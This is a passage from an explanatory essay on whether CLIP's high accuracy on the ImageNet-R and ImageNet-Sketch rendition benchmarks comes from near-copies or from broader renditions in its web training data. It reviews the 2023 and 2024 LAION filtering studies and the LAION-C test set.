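ImageNet-21K is the larger ImageNet collection, with about 21,000 classes, and it also excludes renditions. The Instagram images had hashtags instead of checked labels. Instagram pretraining cut the error by 33.3 points, while ImageNet-21K pretraining cut it by 1.1. (The paper's text gives the Instagram improvement as 37.5%, which doesn't match its own table.)

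Better accuracy on photographs explains only part of the Instagram result. The trend line through six ordinary networks, used earlier to estimate effective robustness, predicts 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R for the Instagram network, which got 75.8%. It predicts 39.7% for the ImageNet-21K network, which got 37.2%. The Instagram prediction is rough because that network's 4.1% error on ImageNet-200 is far outside the six networks' range of 6.2% to 7.9%.

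Hendrycks and colleagues point out that artistic renditions are common on Instagram. Without examining the training images, they couldn't determine whether ImageNet-R was a real distribution shift for the network trained on Instagram data. They therefore relied on the ImageNet-21K result and concluded that pretraining hardly helps on ImageNet-R. That choice is cautious, but comparing the Instagram and ImageNet-21K results doesn't isolate the effect of renditions, because the Instagram dataset was also about 70 times as large and the network trained on it was bigger.

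### Near-copies of the test images

Nobody outside the company could search the Instagram images, but some CLIP models were trained on public data. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with text. They used a CLIP model to turn each image into a vector and counted a test image as having a near-copy if a training image's vector was within a distance of 0.05 from its own.

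| Test set | Test images | With a near-copy in ImageNet-1K's training set | With a near-copy in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 (3.1%) |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 (1.0%) |
| ImageNet-1K validation set | 50,000 | 1,336 (2.7%) | 70 |

The drawings that the two rendition sets share could account for nearly all of the ImageNet-R figure. If the sets share 10,100 drawings, the upper limit from earlier, and 3.1% of those have a near-copy, then about 310 of them have one.

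These numbers are too small to explain CLIP's scores. Even if a model got every one of these images right purely from memory, its accuracy would be at most 3.1 points too high on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.0 on ImageNet-R. The real effect is probably smaller. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified up to 69% of the copied sketches correctly, compared with 35% of the sketches that had no similar image in LAION. If copying caused this whole difference, it would add about one point to the overall score:

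$$0.031 \times (69 - 35) \approx 1.0$$

Copying probably doesn't cause all of it, because a conventional drawing of a lighthouse is both easier to recognise and more likely to have similar images on the web.

### Retraining CLIP without similar images

A cartoon doesn't have to be a copy of a test image to help with it, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed images that were merely similar and trained CLIP again. They used ImageNet-1K to decide how similar was too similar. For a test image $t$, let $s_t$ be its similarity to the closest ImageNet-1K training image, measured as the cosine between their vectors. They then deleted every LAION image $x$ with

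$$s(t, x) > s_t$$

for any test image $t$. Suppose the cartoon cat from the first section has a similarity of 0.6 to its closest ImageNet photograph. (The numbers are invented.) A sticker of the same cat at 0.95 and a different cartoon cat at 0.7 both have to go. A cartoon dog at 0.55 stays. Afterwards the test set is no closer to LAION than it is to ImageNet-1K.

To save computing time, they started from a version of LAION without internal duplicates, which has about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet-1K training photographs. They trained a small CLIP model from scratch on each version of the data:

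| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without images similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the similar images lowered the score by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 on ImageNet-R. Chance would not easily explain drops this large. When the team instead removed a few hundred thousand images similar to one of the photographic test sets, neither score changed by more than about 0.6 points.

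The retrained CLIP kept most of its ability, scoring 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. They estimated that a network trained only on ImageNet-1K with 68.3% accuracy on photographs would score about 14%. They concluded that CLIP's accuracy doesn't come mainly from training images that resemble the test images, and that it must have learned more general features from a large and varied dataset.

The results could equally be explained by models learning from renditions left in the training data. The procedure does not remove the cartoon dog, for example, and a model can learn from it how to interpret outlines and flat colours. One result in the table suggests this, since removing the images similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by as much as removing the images similar to ImageNet-R itself. Many images also remained just below the similarity limit. About 8.9 million of the remaining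 LAION images had more than 90% of the permitted similarity to ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 131,000 images in ImageNet-1K.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues knew that other sketches remained. To remove them all, they would have needed a way to label every image as a rendition or not, and they doubted that anyone could draw that line fairly. It is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph makes the image a rendition.

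### Sorting LAION into natural images and renditions

A year later, a partly overlapping team drew the line anyway. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorted the same 200 million images into three groups according to texture:

- *natural* images keep fine texture, as most photographs and very realistic computer graphics do
- *renditions* have flat or simplified texture
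- *ambiguous* images mix the two or fit neither, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible back.

One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, at 750 to 1,000 per hour. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of these.

The team used 13,000 of the labelled images to train classifiers based on a large CLIP model and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They chose one classifier to find natural images and another to find renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the images it selected in the tuning set had the right label. Because the thresholds were so strict, the classifiers found only 44% of the natural images and 41% of the renditions in the 3,000 test images. The selection produced two new datasets, LAION-Natural with about 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million.

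The classifiers identified 16 million clear renditions in LAION, and about 12 million of them were still there after the 2023 procedure had removed images similar to any of the six test sets. At the ordinary, less strict threshold, renditions made up 13.9% of LAION and 1.2% of the ImageNet-1K training set.

### Training on natural images alone

The team then trained small CLIP models on 57 million images each, with and without renditions. Below, accuracy on photographs is averaged over five test sets, and accuracy on renditions over seven: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five styles from DomainNet.

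| Training data | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions in CLIP's training data nearly doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Separate results for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch appear only in plots, which show that the effective robustness of the CLIP model trained only on natural images is much closer to that of ImageNet-trained networks.

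The cleaned test sets contain only images that the strict classifier labeled as renditions. The natural-only model does 4.2 points worse on them than on the full sets, while the two models with added renditions do slightly better. So some of the natural-only model's correct answers on the full sets probably came from images that look like photographs.

A model doesn't need 13 million renditions to do well. The model trained on the random LAION sample did about as well with an estimated 4.5 to 7.9 million, though the sample also contained many ambiguous images, which may have helped. In another experiment, models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Models seem to learn most of what an object looks like from photographs, and a modest number of drawings then helps a lot.

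There are two reasons for caution. First, Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't control which objects appear in each dataset. A collection of natural images will contain hardly any triceratops, for example, so a model trained on it may fail on a drawing of one because its training images didn't include the animal in any form. The equal accuracies on photographs suggest that this isn't a large problem for most classes. Second, many current models train on billions of images. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, the natural-only model reached about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on random LAION images, and this share was stable from 4 million training images to 57 million. I expect the pattern to continue, but nobody has shown that it does at a billion.

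The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Removing close lookalikes of the test images lowers CLIP's accuracy on renditions by a few points, while removing nearly all renditions cuts it roughly in half. CLIP therefore mostly needs experience with renditions in general rather than with close lookalikes. An open question, raised in the 2023 paper, is whether a model could learn to recognise sketches of dogs from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. Answering it would require removing the renditions of some classes from the training data and keeping those of others.

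Renditions in the training data are not a concern for classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K. The 2024 team also trained ResNet-50 on the roughly one million ImageNet photographs left after they filtered out renditions, and found no significant difference on any test set.

### Photographs in the test sets

The same team labelled 1,000 images from each test set by hand and also ran their classifiers on the complete sets, at the ordinary threshold:

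| | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, by hand | 2.2% | 11.9% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet-R, by classifier | 9.8% | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, by hand | 4.9% | 1.4% | 93.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, by classifier | 3.7% | 11.0% | 85.3% |

I'd trust the hand labels more, especially for ImageNet-R, where the classifiers label more than four times as many images natural as the hand labels do. Some of these images belong in the test set. A photograph of a plush lobster, for example, counts as a rendition, but a texture-based rule may label it natural or ambiguous because it has so much fine texture. The natural images in ImageNet-Sketch are harder to justify because the dataset was supposed to contain only drawings. Some may be black-and-white photographs that Google returned and the manual cleaning missed.

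The effect on a weak classifier can be noticeable. Suppose ResNet-50 recognises the natural images in each set as often as it recognises ordinary photographs. Its accuracy on the remaining images of ImageNet-R would then be

$$\frac{36.1 - 0.022 \times 92.1}{0.978} \approx 34.8\%$$

or 1.3 points below its published score. With the classifiers' figure of 9.75%, it would be only about 30%. On ImageNet-Sketch, the hand-labelled share lowers ResNet-50 from 22.9% to about 20.2%. Strong models change much less, because their accuracies on photographs and renditions are closer together.

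### Is it cheating to learn from renditions?

Most people learn what a cartoon lion looks like from cartoons. A model that has learned from millions of drawings and then recognises a new one likewise has the ability that ImageNet-R tests. A company that wants to sort stickers has no reason to prefer a model trained only on photographs. Training on broad data is also the most effective known method for reducing error on ImageNet-R. ResNeXt-101 had an error of 24.2% with Instagram pretraining, compared with 47.9% with DeepAugment and AugMix.

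I think this defence is right about what the accuracy measures. As long as few test images have copies in the training data, 90% on ImageNet-R means the model recognises most renditions of these 200 classes. The defence fails only when people use the same number as evidence of robustness, meaning that the model will cope with kinds of images it hasn't seen.

For networks that have seen hardly any renditions, the score shows how much of what they learned from photographs transfers to pictures that look different. A high score is weak evidence of such transfer if the model was trained on web data, so it gives little reason to expect good results on, say, thermal images or a new style of drawing. The accuracy gap and effective robustness have the same limitation because both compare photographs with renditions on the assumption that renditions are new to the model.

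Differences in training data also make it harder to compare training methods. If one model beats another by ten points on ImageNet-Sketch and they trained on different web data, the higher-scoring model may have a better architecture, or it may have trained on more sketches. The comparison is still fair if both models trained on the same data.

### What an evaluator can check

The simplest check is to search the training data for near-copies, as in the 2023 study, and score the model again without the affected test images. This takes no retraining, but it requires access to the data, which the developers of many leading models don't publish. Public collections also lose images over time. LAION consists of links, and by the time of the 2023 study, about 23 million of the 400 million images had disappeared. The result also depends on the similarity threshold, since a stricter one misses cropped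 or recoloured copies and a looser one counts two different drawings of the same strawberry as copies. The model that measures similarity can also miss some similarities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that their choice largely agreed with a larger CLIP model, with correlations of 0.87 for ImageNet-Sketch and 0.90 for ImageNet-R, but two CLIP models may well miss the same ones. A search for copies also doesn't detect the effect of other renditions in the training data, which is much larger.

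Measuring that effect directly requires filtering the training data and retraining the model. The 2024 team trained about 28 small CLIP models, which took roughly 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Only a developer could afford to do this for a large model. An evaluator with access to the training data can at least use a random sample to estimate what share of the images are renditions, which would show whether the test can fairly be called "unfamiliar".

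Cleaning a test set removes its photographs but leaves the renditions in the training data. The strict filter also discards many good images. It keeps only 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images, although 86% of the hand-labelled sample were renditions. In ImageNet-Sketch, it keeps 34,564 drawings and removes nine classes entirely. Pictures with very flat textures are presumably more likely to pass the filter, so the cleaned sets have a different mix of styles, and scores on them aren't comparable with published ones.

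New test sets can contain images that are rare even on the web. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted ImageNet validation photographs in six artificial ways. One distortion rebuilds the photograph from small tiles of other pictures, and another redraws it in short vertical lines. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, and the task is to choose among 16 broad categories. To check that the images were unusual, they compared features of their set, and of an older set of blurred and noisy photographs called ImageNet-C, with features of LAION. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 away from LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40 away. They also count the lower accuracies on LAION-C as evidence, but this is weaker because an image can be hard to classify without being unfamiliar.

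The best model in Li and colleagues' table averaged 67.5% on LAION-C, GPT-4o got 54.1%, and the best of 19 human participants got 55.2%. These models are now old. The results show that web-trained models can recognise at least some strange images, which counts against the idea that they only recognise what they have seen. But LAION-C contains no drawings or toys, so it can't replace ImageNet-R as a test of renditions. It would also lose its value if developers trained on it. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on distorted photographs of this kind, its accuracy on images with the vertical-lines distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%.

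To test a model on renditions it can't have memorised, an evaluator could commission new drawings and keep them offline. This would work even when the developer keeps the training data secret. But drawings would still not be a new kind of image for a model trained on millions of others.
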